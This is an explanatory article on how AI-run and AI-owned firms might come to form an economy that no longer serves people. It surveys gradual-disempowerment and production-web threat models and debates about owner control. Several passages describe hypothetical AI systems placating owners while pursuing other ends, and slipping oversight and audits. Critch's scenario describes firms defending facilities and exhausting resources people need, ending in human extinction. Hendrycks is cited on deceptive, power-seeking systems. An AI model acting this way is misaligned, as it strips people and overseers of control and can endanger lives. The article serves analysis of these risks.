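# AI-run firms and an economy that no longer serves human needs

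## The parts people play in an economy

A decoupled economy is a hypothetical economy whose output and growth no longer depend on human work, ownership or consumption. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) discuss it as something that could follow from AI-run firms, in which AI systems do almost all the work and make almost all the management decisions, whoever owns them. In these scenarios, AI systems first run firms for human owners, later own firms themselves, and eventually trade mainly with one another. Production keeps growing but no longer serves people.

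Whether an economy could stop serving human needs depends on what makes it serve them now. People take part in an economy as workers, as owners and managers, and as consumers, and each role gives them some influence over what firms make.

Workers can strike, quit or avoid a trade they dislike. Owners decide where to invest and whom to put in charge, and managers decide day to day what to make, whom to buy from and what prices to charge. Consumers can choose not to buy, and a firm whose goods nobody buys will close. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) count strikes, boycotts and choice of employer among the deliberate ways of steering an economy. They think people's unplanned influence is larger, and they are probably right. Farmers grow wheat because people buy bread, though hardly anyone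 buys bread to steer the wheat market.

The human parts are also large in money terms. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that around 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of everything a country produces in a period) pays for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. These figures divide the same total in different ways, by income and by spending, so they need not add up to 100%. Figures in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* imply that employees' pay, which excludes what self-employed people earn, was about 51% of the value the economy added at the end of 2025.

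### One cup of coffee

Suppose a nurse pays $5 for a coffee. The café's owner pays $2 of it to the barista in wages, 75 cents to the landlord in rent and 25 cents to the bank in interest, spends $1.50 on beans, milk and cups, and keeps the remaining 50 cents as profit. The roaster divides its part of the $1.50 in the same way, and so do the haulier and the coffee farmer. If we ignore taxes and worn-out machines, the whole $5 ends up as somebody's income.

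The nurse most likely got the $5 from a hospital's payroll. A retired nurse might have paid with a dividend, the part of a company's profit paid to its shareholders. The barista and the landlord will spend their shares of the $5 on groceries, bus fares and, eventually, nursing. Economists call this loop the circular flow of income. In a Macmillan textbook's version, firms pay households wages, rents, interest and profits, and households spend this income on what the firms sell.

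Kulveit and colleagues, who also use coffee as their example, write that consumers can reliably get it because they have money, and that they have money mainly because they can do useful work. A nurse who is laid off still has the right to buy coffee but loses the wages that paid for it. Unless dividends, rents or government payments replace those wages, people who lose their influence as workers also lose much of their influence as consumers.

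### Final demand and saving

Most disputes about a decoupled economy involve the word "final", which has a technical meaning. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figures, explains it with a car. A tyre plant sells tyres to a car plant, and the car plant sells the finished car. Anyone who added up both sales would count the tyres twice. Statisticians therefore treat the tyres as an intermediate input and subtract them. Final demand consists of purchases that no firm uses up in making something else in the same period, and it has four components:

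GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Household consumption is spending by people on goods and services for their own use. Investment is mostly spending by firms on things that stay productive for more than a year, such as buildings, machines, software and research, but it also includes new houses and additions to firms' stocks of goods. Net exports are exports minus imports.

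Firms already sell to one another on a huge scale. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the gross output of all US industries in 2007 was $26.2 trillion, which double-counts goods and services used to make other goods and services. GDP, which leaves out those inputs, was $14.5 trillion, so the inputs came to $11.7 trillion. Trade between firms therefore doesn't by itself show that an economy has decoupled from human needs, which depends on who the final buyers are.

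The buyer in a final purchase need not be a person. A new car counts as consumption when a family buys it and as investment when a taxi company adds it to its fleet, and both purchases are part of final demand. Machine demand, meaning spending on what AI systems and the firms they run need to operate and multiply, does not fit into a single accounting category. A data centre's chips are investment, its electricity is an intermediate input, and bare land bought for it is not part of output at all, because nobody produced it. The definition of final demand allows it to rise year after year through purchases that no household makes, but does not establish whether an economy could sustain this.

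How much of an economy's output people consume depends on the saving rate, the share of income that its recipients reinvest instead of consuming. With government and foreign trade left out, and the saving rate written as *s*:

consumption = (1 − *s*) × output

Suppose an economy produces 100 and saves 20%, so people consume 80. If output grows tenfold to 1,000 but the saving rate rises to 95%, people consume 50. They are worse off, even though nobody has stolen from them. If the saving rate had stayed at 20%, they would consume 800.

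Saving is not a loss to the saver. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the System of National Accounts, the international standard, defines saving as the income left over after consumption and notes that savers must in general use it to acquire some asset. Whoever holds the asset can draw on it later. The 950 that went into investment is therefore bad for people only if somebody else owns what it bought, or if those assets are never used to pay for consumption.

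### Owning a firm and controlling it

Ownership is the legal claim on a firm's profits and assets. Control is the practical power to decide what the firm does. In a corner shop, one person usually has both. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in 3,000 companies has a tiny claim on each of them but controls none of them. If the teacher lives only on this kind of property income, the teacher is a rentier, a person who lives on income from property without working or managing the property.

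The United Nations standard recognises two main kinds of unit that can own assets in their own right: households, and legal entities such as corporations and governments. An AI system is neither, but a corporation can own shares in another corporation, and a chain of owners may pass through many legal entities before it reaches a person. The human share of wealth is the fraction of all productive assets that people own and can draw on. The second condition excludes shares that are held in a person's name but never pay that person any money.

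### A battery maker in four stages

Debates about AI and the economy often mix up four stages: AI does the work, AI manages the firm, AI owns the firm, and AI-owned firms trade mainly with one another. People have a different kind of influence at each stage, which is easiest to see by following one firm through all four. The firm used here, Marlow, is invented, like the battery company that Scott Alexander automates step by step in *Ascended Economy?* (2016).

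Marlow makes batteries for electric cars. It employs 400 people under a human chief executive. Its founding family owns 60% and a teachers' pension fund the other 40%. It sells its batteries to a carmaker, which sells the cars to ordinary drivers.

**AI does the work.** Robots take over the production line, and AI systems take over design, purchasing and accounts. The 400 employees leave, so nobody is left who can strike or refuse to build something. The chief executive still decides what Marlow makes, the owners can still dismiss the chief executive, and drivers still decide whether to buy. The division is roughly similar at companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handing over work, handing over the review of that work, and handing over decisions. At Anthropic, one of these companies, AI systems write more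 than 90% of the code that goes into the codebase, but people at such companies still set the overall direction and make the most important choices.

**AI manages the firm.** Marlow's owners replace the chief executive with an AI system that sets prices, picks suppliers and plans new factories. Marlow is now an AI-run firm, but it serves people as much as before, because drivers still get batteries and the profits still pay for teachers' retirements. The owners keep the right to take the profits, change the system's goal, or switch to another system. But they no longer have a chief executive to explain what is going on, so they can control the firm only to the extent that they can find out what it is doing.

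Existing businesses show that this stage can mix human and AI roles. The startup Skyfall AI uses a network of AI agents to run three small digital businesses that it bought. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. The stages also do not have to come in order. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, so AI manages there while people do the physical work.

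**AI owns the firm.** Marlow's family and the pension fund sell to an investment company that an AI system runs and that has no human beneficiary. Or they never sell, but over the years they lose any practical way to replace the system or take money out. In both cases Marlow becomes an AI-owned firm, meaning that its profits and final decisions belong, in law or in practice, to an AI system and not to any person. The system decides where Marlow's earnings go. Drivers can still influence Marlow because it needs their money, and governments can still tax and regulate it, but the teachers no longer have any influence.

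People own Andon Market and an AI system, Luna, manages it, although the shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and signs a motto with "Luna, Owner". According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the shop's owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Fortune reported that Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, formally employs the two workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a similar split for AI agents in general, which would act through corporations called "A-corps", each with a human owner. The paper also discusses the objection that such a scheme could hasten a future in which AI systems control much of the economy. That could happen even if people remained the legal owners.

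**AI-owned firms trade mainly with one another.** Marlow stops supplying the carmaker and sells to a haulage firm instead. The haulage firm's driverless trucks carry ore to a smelter, which supplies a chip plant, which supplies the data centres on which all these firms run. AI systems own every firm in the chain, and none of the final customers are human. People have no hold over Marlow as workers, managers, owners or customers. Their only remaining leverage comes from any land or minerals the firms must still rent or buy from them, and from whatever their governments can enforce. A single firm like this would matter little, but if most firms were like this and could keep growing, the economy would have decoupled.

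Suppose instead that Marlow sells only to the haulage firm, while the family and the teachers still own Marlow and people own the other firms in the chain. No person buys anything from these firms, but people still benefit from them because they receive the profits and spend them elsewhere on things they want.

### Rich without steering

People may also live well in an economy they do not direct. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. People keep substantial wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks.

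Suppose people own 90% of an economy whose productive assets are worth 100, and some decades later own 2% of one worth 10,000. Their holdings have more than doubled, from 90 to 200, but they have become minor customers in a world whose factories, mines and laboratories mostly belong to others. People could also lose control with no fall in their share, if they own everything on paper but approve whatever their AI managers propose. Kulveit and colleagues think either outcome would be bad even if living standards never fell, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. A reader who cares mostly about living standards may worry instead about whether such a small share would keep supporting a comfortable life.

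### Where the positions part

Two arguments dominate the debate. The competition argument is the claim that rivalry between firms rewards those that spend least on people, until production stops serving them. The ownership argument is the claim that firms go on serving people because people own them and buy what they make. Other writers think that both depend on something more basic, whether property rights hold at all. Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

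1. *Does an economy need human buyers?* If machine demand can take the place of household consumption for good, people lose their hold as consumers. If every chain of production must in the end satisfy some person's wish, firms like the last version of Marlow could exist only as accidents.
2. *Do human owners keep up?* People eat, travel and retire on their profits. An AI-owned firm could reinvest nearly everything. With equal returns its assets would grow faster than theirs, and the human share of wealth would fall, perhaps slowly enough not to matter for centuries and perhaps not.
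3. *Does ownership bring control?* The teachers owned 40% of Marlow throughout the stage at which an AI system managed it. Could they have changed its course, or even noticed that it needed changing?
4. *Does property last?* A share is a claim that courts and governments enforce. People who no longer work, manage or fight would depend on others to go on honouring it, and those others might be AI systems or the few people who command them.

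## The argument that competition detaches production from people

The competition argument appeared in fiction long before anyone defended it. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in *Galaxy* magazine in 1955, a network of automatic factories built during a world war is still making and delivering consumer goods years later. The survivors want to take back production before the factories use up the world's resources, but they can't find a way to give the network orders. They eventually trick neighbouring factories into fighting over rare materials. In the ruins of one factory, they find machinery still sending out "metal seeds", each of which will build a small new factory.

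Dick's factories at least supply people, whereas the economy in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) leaves them behind. Its hero sets out early on to "set the companies free", and posthuman minds end up trading under a system called Economics 2.0, in which ordinary people cannot compete and go bankrupt. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009), a blog post from the financial crisis, highlights the novel's joke that this system "eats the original conscious instigators". Canavan's *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reads stories of this kind as pictures of real economies. It points out that a free market is just as far outside any one person's control as the planned economy, which Cold War television often cast as an inhuman machine that ran people's lives.

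The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into the study of existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues recount in their survey of earlier work that his 2014 book described a society of great wealth with nobody to enjoy it, a "Disneyland with no children". Bostrom worried that growth might do away with conscious beings altogether, and was less concerned with who would own the firms or buy their products.

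### Robot firms with robot owners

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out how an ordinary economy could stop serving human needs. He describes a battery company that at first depends on people who want something other than batteries. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a suburban mother needs a car to take her child to soccer practice.

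The company then goes through much the same stages as Marlow, the invented battery maker, until an algorithm-run fund owns it. Replacing each person is good for profits, but it also removes somebody whose wishes tied the company to something outside business. If the same thing happened everywhere, Alexander writes, the economy could keep building mines, railways and factories, and might even reach other planets, while being "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

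The profit motive easily explains the early replacements, since the owners gain from them. The last ones are harder to explain this way, because people put money into an algorithm-run fund expecting to get back more, which they then spend. Alexander sees this difficulty and devotes a good part of the essay to it.

Alexander asks whether two firms could keep each other going without any human customer. One would make mining robots from steel, and the other would use mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product, so the pair could expand until they had covered the universe in steel and robots that nobody else wanted. Alexander concludes that such a closed loop would form only by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for one. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones could sell to those companies, and so on. He also thinks people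 should always be the "stockholders of last resort", because any chain of companies investing in companies starts with a human investor, though he adds "(is this right?)".

In one small accident, two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Alexander also imagines a slower kind of accident, in which a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest consumer and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly. If each layer passed on 99% of the purpose it received, to use an invented number, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be left after a hundred layers. Buyers can send back a bad part, but no buyer checks the whole chain. As a real-world example, he gives a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, from which traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he isn't sure whose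 needs it serves.

If people do remain the owners and final buyers, a vast economy serving a few billion of them would start to do ridiculous things, such as fetching glacier water from Pluto. Alexander thinks this would be a really good outcome for a while, provided that everyone got some shares. In the long run, he worries that companies smarter than their regulators would find a way around every rule. A company told to maximise shareholder value might even kill its shareholders, if other companies could replace them as investors. Although his essay gave the "ascended economy" its name, he does not expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

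### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario that does not rely on an accident. "Multipolar" means many powerful actors are involved, and no single AI system or government takes over.

The argument begins with competing technology companies selling office software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost their whole job, including some tasks that take soft skills, such as settling conflicts among staff. Firms that don't install it fall behind. A manager at Marlow, for example, would have good reason to install it because a rival that already has it quotes prices in a minute, while Marlow takes a week.

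Automated firms then start to prefer dealing with one another, because they negotiate and close deals faster than other firms and lose time when they have to wait for human suppliers. A small economy forms among mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site and electricity. Together these companies can operate with no input from anyone outside the group, which Critch calls a production web. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received very generous retirement packages.

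Hardly anybody has grounds for complaint at this point, because goods are plentiful and cheap. This weakens antitrust law as a defence, since antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. The firms also switch from banks to faster digital currencies, which leaves auditors little to examine. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies slowly use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people, unlike machines, need to live.

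Critch retells the story in several versions, all of which end in human extinction. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. In a fast version, software-run organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days and win people over with free houses.

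He calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that it tends to get back on course after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" that it does not much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even though people change places along the way.

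In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If Marlow's manager refuses the software, Marlow shrinks and its rival takes the orders, so about as much of the industry ends up automated as if the manager had accepted it. Nobody in the story is to blame in the usual sense, because each manager makes a defensible choice and a different choice by any one of them would change very little. Critch infers that correcting or shutting down a single company might not help, and that changing the conditions for all companies could be easier, just as it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of going along.

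The story is more convincing about automation than about what happens afterwards. One commenter, who tells everyone they mentor to study the post, objects that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a firm. The account of the companies' goals also has a gap. Critch loosely describes their goal as "maximizing production" and says that their true objectives are opaque results of training. But shareholders want profits they can spend, and few of them want production for its own sake, so at some point the companies must have stopped doing what their owners wanted. Competition could make this harder to notice or fix, but it is much less clear that competition would cause it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has asked why firms whose AI systems were faithful to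 their owners would behave this way.

In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a personal estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely because automated industries become able to sustain themselves without people. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

### Why markets have served people so far

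Critch explains why firms might stop needing people, while Kulveit and colleagues ask why firms ever served them. They point out that markets have no built-in ethics and that human trafficking is still a sizeable industry because there is demand for it. They argue that markets have mostly given people what they want because firms needed human labour to make things and human spending to sell them. Economies and states also needed people to function, so although they have done terrible things to people, those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An economy run by AI systems could fail to meet those needs and keep functioning.

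Earlier machines did not end the dependence on people because they took over only particular tasks. A calculator did arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sums to do and how to interpret the answers, so people moved on to that work. An AI system that can also choose and interpret the sums leaves people with no other work to move to. When people stop earning wages, firms also lose a reason to cater to them as customers.

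Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that push firms in this direction. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that let AI systems decide. Software is far easier to copy than expertise, since training a human expert takes years and copying a program takes only computing power. Minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions apply to human workers, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Finally, workers and firms have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. This can speed up the replacement, because an employer that stops training apprentices has no skilled workers to choose from five years later.

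Wages may not give much warning. In a simplified model adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. Workers could therefore have several good years whether or not the scenario was unfolding.

People could live comfortably and lose only their influence, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe a harsher outcome, which they call absolute disempowerment. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy gets richer. Firms might let the supply chains for human goods decay because other customers pay better. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could still be very cheap, even for people who cannot pay their rent. Kulveit and colleagues compare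 people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system that the animals neither understand nor influence.

People have sources of spending power besides wages, though the need for labour may be part of why governments protect the claims of people who no longer work. The end of wages would be much less alarming if everyone could live on dividends as securely as a well-off pensioner does now.

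Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agrees with almost everything in the paper, thinks it leaves out a premise that deals with this case. The premise, which he adds in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that fewer and fewer AI systems will be under any owner's practical control, because people who let their systems act freely will beat people who insist on supervising theirs. He spelled this out after the economist Tyler Cowen replied to the paper. Mowshowitz read the reply as assuming that people would own all AI systems and so control them.

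The argument seems to need this premise, because without it people who lose their jobs may still direct the economy as owners. Mowshowitz offers little evidence for it beyond the incentive itself and a prediction that many people will deliberately make their systems autonomous.

Mowshowitz also writes that the scenario does not require AI systems to be misaligned, to disobey, to revolt or to collude. A system can obey its owners and still be outside their control. Suppose Marlow's owners tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, then leave it alone for ten years because every interruption costs them sales. The system follows its instructions the whole time, and by the end the owners may have no idea how to run the company without it.

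### Selection against paying people

The same worry appears in ecological economics, a field that studies economies as physical systems with limited resources. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) uses a thought experiment to ask which firms would grow if engineers had solved the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals they are given, technology were about as advanced as it could get, and governments did little except support markets.

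He builds on economists who hold that firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, the money they keep after paying everyone else. For all firms together, and in simplified form:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to households that own or lend capital − depreciation − taxes

Depreciation is the cost of worn-out equipment, and output here excludes what firms buy from one another. A single firm works in a similar way. It might produce 100, pay 50 in wages, 10 to its owners and lenders and 15 in tax, and lose 10 to depreciation, which leaves it with 15. A rival replaces its workers with machines, which triples depreciation to 30, and pays no wages and nothing to owners or lenders. With the same tax bill it keeps 55, so it can build new factories more than three times as fast. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what kind of firm spreads under Pueyo's assumptions, even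 if nobody chooses that result or programs an AI system to pursue it.

In the equation, people have two sources of income, and competition threatens both. Wages might fall to zero, though Pueyo is more cautious about this than many writers on AI, because machines need scarce minerals while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, so people might remain cheaper for some jobs. In that case, he expects wages to drop to the minimum people need to survive and work, and ever more skilful advertising to keep them addicted to both consumption and work.

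Payments to owners might disappear too. Firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms that have no effective owner or are owned by other firms. Dividends that one firm pays to another stay within the business sector and can finance more growth. Once people receive little or nothing, nearly all remaining demand would be firms' own investment. He says this investment would serve no purpose and would exist only because firms that reinvest outgrow the rest.

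Pueyo thinks that large shareholders can't count on doing well from automation, though they usually do in accounts of it. He argues that once AI systems allocate capital better than investors do, an owner who draws profits from a firm lives off it like a parasite, contributing nothing. Natural parasites often die young but survive as a species by breeding fast, which shareholders cannot do. Pueyo hopes that this danger will persuade some rich people to support an economy that does not depend on growth. Such biological comparisons are old, and his history of the subject starts in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when a writer called Cellarius predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

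This argument has two weak points. First, retained earnings, like other saving, are a loss to people only if no person can ever draw on them. Second, a firm without owners can outgrow its rivals only after somebody has founded and financed it, and most investors want a return. Pueyo notes that a few companies without staff already existed in 2014, but a company without staff can still have shareholders. He also admits that it is unclear whether the economy as a whole would grow fastest if each firm maximised its own growth.

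### Where the versions disagree

In all four accounts, firms replace people for ordinary business reasons. The accounts differ on what drives the later stages and how badly people fare.

| Account | What drives it | Must the AI systems be misaligned? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascended Economy?* | Profit at first, then accidental loops and drift | Not for the economy to drift; yes for disaster | Possibly rich for a while, later in danger |
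| Critch | Competition to produce and trade faster | In effect yes, though none of them needs to plan any harm | They die as vital resources run out |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of the leverage that work and spending gave people | No | Powerless, perhaps destitute, possibly extinct |
| Pueyo | Selection for firms that keep and reinvest their earnings | No | Poor and exploited, or gone, the rich included |

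The disagreement about misalignment is partly about what the word means. An AI system can be perfectly aligned with its firm even if the firm no longer serves anyone's interests. Pueyo's systems are aligned in this sense, because they do exactly what helps their firms grow. Making every AI system obedient would prevent Alexander's company from killing its shareholders by mistake, but it would not change which firms grow fastest unless the owners also made sure that money kept flowing back to people.

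Some of these outcomes also require more to go wrong than others. People can lose influence just by owning a shrinking share of a growing economy, or by letting their systems decide everything. To become poor, they must also face rising prices for things they cannot do without. Extinction requires that firms take or ruin what people need to survive, and that no government, charity or surviving owner steps in. Critch's story, the most vivid of the four, requires the most to go wrong.

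### The argument in seven premises

None of these writers sets out the competition argument in exactly this form, but together they rely on the following claims:

1. *AI systems can replace people almost everywhere.* They do nearly all the work and management that firms need, repairs and physical labour included, at a lower cost. Firms that keep calling people in for the difficult cases would be evidence against this.
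2. *Competition punishes firms that keep people in charge.* The pressure is weaker wherever monopoly profits, loyal customers or regulation protect slower firms.
3. *Machine demand can replace household consumption for good.* Firms can keep growing by selling to one another, and not only for a few years during an investment boom. Economists have built formal models of such an economy.
4. *Firms that pay people little outgrow firms that pay them well.* The human share of wealth then falls, at a speed that depends on saving rates and returns.
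5. *Owners lose practical control.* People may still hold the shares, but they cannot understand, redirect or replace the AI systems that run their firms.
6. *Law and government do not stop the process.* AI systems come to own firms in law or in practice, and countries that forbid this lose ground to countries that allow it.
7. *Firms outbid people for necessities.* They can pay more than households for land, energy and whatever else both of them need.

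People could end up rich but powerless if AI systems replaced them, firms that kept human supervision lost out to competitors, and owners lost control of their firms. This could happen even if firms still sold most of their output to human customers. For the economy to decouple from people, demand from machines would also have to sustain itself without human buyers, because firms that depended on those buyers would need them to have money. People would become poor only if their income fell behind the price of necessities.

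The argument depends largely on whether owners lose control. Owners who can still give orders can tell a firm to pay dividends, accept slower growth or stop buying up farmland. Competition might make those orders so expensive that some owners would not give them. But an owner who gives up some growth to live well has not necessarily lost anything they care about, and a firm that grows more slowly than its rivals does not always go out of business.

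## The argument that human owners and buyers keep firms serving people

A firm's profit goes to its owners, who want it for what they can do with it. Suppose Marlow pays its 400 workers $30 million a year and makes a profit of $20 million, of which $12 million goes to the founding family and $8 million to the teachers' pension fund. Robots costing $10 million a year then replace the workers. If sales stay the same, profit rises to $40 million, which gives the family $24 million and the fund $16 million.

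Automation has hurt Marlow's workers, but the firm still serves the same owners. The family can spend its $24 million on houses, give it to a hospital or leave it in the firm, in which case they own a bigger firm and can choose again next year. According to the ownership argument, automating a firm's work doesn't change whom the firm serves.

### Christiano's challenge to Critch

Paul Christiano made this argument to Critch in the comments on the post that introduced the production web, a story in which automated companies trade among themselves until people can no longer survive. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, had objected that the companies' AI systems were misaligned with their owners. Critch asked for an example of a decision that showed this.

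Christiano replied that a firm loyal to its shareholders would do nearly everything the companies in the story do. It would automate fully, join the network of fast-trading companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why firms produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds, so it's unclear at what step a loyal firm would use its resources against its shareholders.

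He applied this argument to two scenes. When the boards lose track of what their companies are doing, he asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain it to them. When oxygen runs short, he argued, a firm that works for shareholders who need oxygen should try as hard to secure it as it does electricity.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times has 43 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. In his account of how the shortfall would grow, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, perhaps even after the AI warns that its decisions will get worse. Every board wishes the others would stop,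 but the boards never reach an agreement, and antitrust law gets in the way of one. Each part of the system acts acceptably to the people in charge of it, but the system as a whole moves toward an outcome none of them wanted.

Christiano disagreed that such a firm was only slightly misaligned. He considered two kinds of system central examples of misalignment: one that keeps its owner content from day to day while moving further from what the owner wants, and one that takes somebody's property and returns it on request only if the owner has been checking on it daily. He added that the companies in the story don't maximise profit in the normal sense, because their shareholders never receive any real resources.

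Critch suggested another route, in which two cultures both hope to preserve human values, but one has a subculture that cares only about efficient business. That culture pulls ahead, the other copies it, and the production-minded parts of both end up cooperating better than the cultures themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. Such a deal is possible, but it would make both firms richer and does not explain why the money would never reach their shareholders.

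Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side, argued that governments would have AI advisers too. If those advisers were honest, they would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction in this way within the century.

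Part of the disagreement is over what counts as misalignment. Another participant suggested that this also depends on how much work the board's check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a firm that skips them may be only slightly misaligned at the start, but if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the firm had a serious alignment problem from the beginning.

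Christiano has the stronger argument about how the story ends, because Critch never identifies the decision by which a firm that still answers to its owners lets them suffocate. But Critch's portrayal of the boards is believable, since people do stop checking on things that seem to work. The ownership argument depends on owners being able to take charge again after years of not doing so, and the history of absentee shareholders gives some indication of how often they succeed.

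Another comment in the discussion was that companies aim to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. A teacher whose pension fund owns part of Marlow gains when the share price rises, but may also live downstream from the factory. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, uses the term "amoral drift" for the way competition wears down a company's other aims. The term comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict that market pressure and weak legal safeguards will slowly eliminate companies' social missions. The article suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted, because Microsoft, its investor and supplier, and OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated after the nonprofit board fired him. This fits Critch's account of competition, but any drift was towards what an investor and the employees wanted.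 The ownership argument is only that firms will serve their owners, not that they will be good.

### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

The first welfare theorem makes the link between markets and human wants exact. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, explains that an outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one consumer better off without making another worse off. Under the theorem, an economy with a competitive market for everything reaches such an outcome whenever those markets are in equilibrium. The theorem also needs the mild assumption that consumers would always prefer some small change in what they have.

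To prove this, suppose a rearrangement would make a nurse better off and nobody worse off. The nurse can't afford the new basket of goods at current prices, or the nurse would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket costs at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something better. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everyone's combined income, which includes all the profits that firms pay out. Firms could supply them only by making more profit at current prices, which is impossible because they already make as much as they can.

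AI managers could violate several conditions of the first welfare theorem. Shen, in *First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*, defines a competitive equilibrium as one in which firms and consumers take prices as given, each firm maximises its profit at those prices, and supply equals demand. AI-run firms that grew very large, or learned to keep prices high together, would no longer take prices as given. The last step of the proof would fail if a firm's AI manager pursued size instead of profit, and Christiano asked Critch to account for this kind of firm.

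The requirement that everything have a market is harder to meet. Nobody sells the atmosphere, so a company that uses up oxygen pays nothing for it. Hammond shows that a charge equal to the total harm done to everyone would in principle solve this, though somebody would have to work out the harm to each person. AI managers could make this existing problem much larger by producing more.

Economists who use the theorem to judge markets usually also assume consumer sovereignty, the idea that people choose what is good for them. Hammond calls this an ethical judgement and notes that most governments reject it for narcotics and children's schooling. The assumption would be harder to defend if AI-run firms became very good at persuading people to want whatever they sold.

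Even if every condition holds, the theorem guarantees very little to people who own nothing. In Hammond's example, a dictator consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive, and the result can be Pareto efficient because helping the slaves would leave the dictator with less. Starvation can be efficient for the same reason. The theorem also applies to any buyer with preferences and wealth, so an economist could model an AI-owned firm as another consumer. An economy that supplied such firms while people went hungry might then count as Pareto efficient.

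### Do markets breed AI systems for what buyers want?

Pueyo compares competition between firms to natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar argument about AI systems. He writes that companies and governments will adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and that those systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like dog breeding than blind natural selection, because companies choose which AI systems to develop and release, and customers choose which to buy. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, since they vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, but dogs meet these conditions too. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but a breeder can select for almost anything. Most dogs are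 friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce, and a dog that attacks people rarely gets the chance.

They don't think fierce competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

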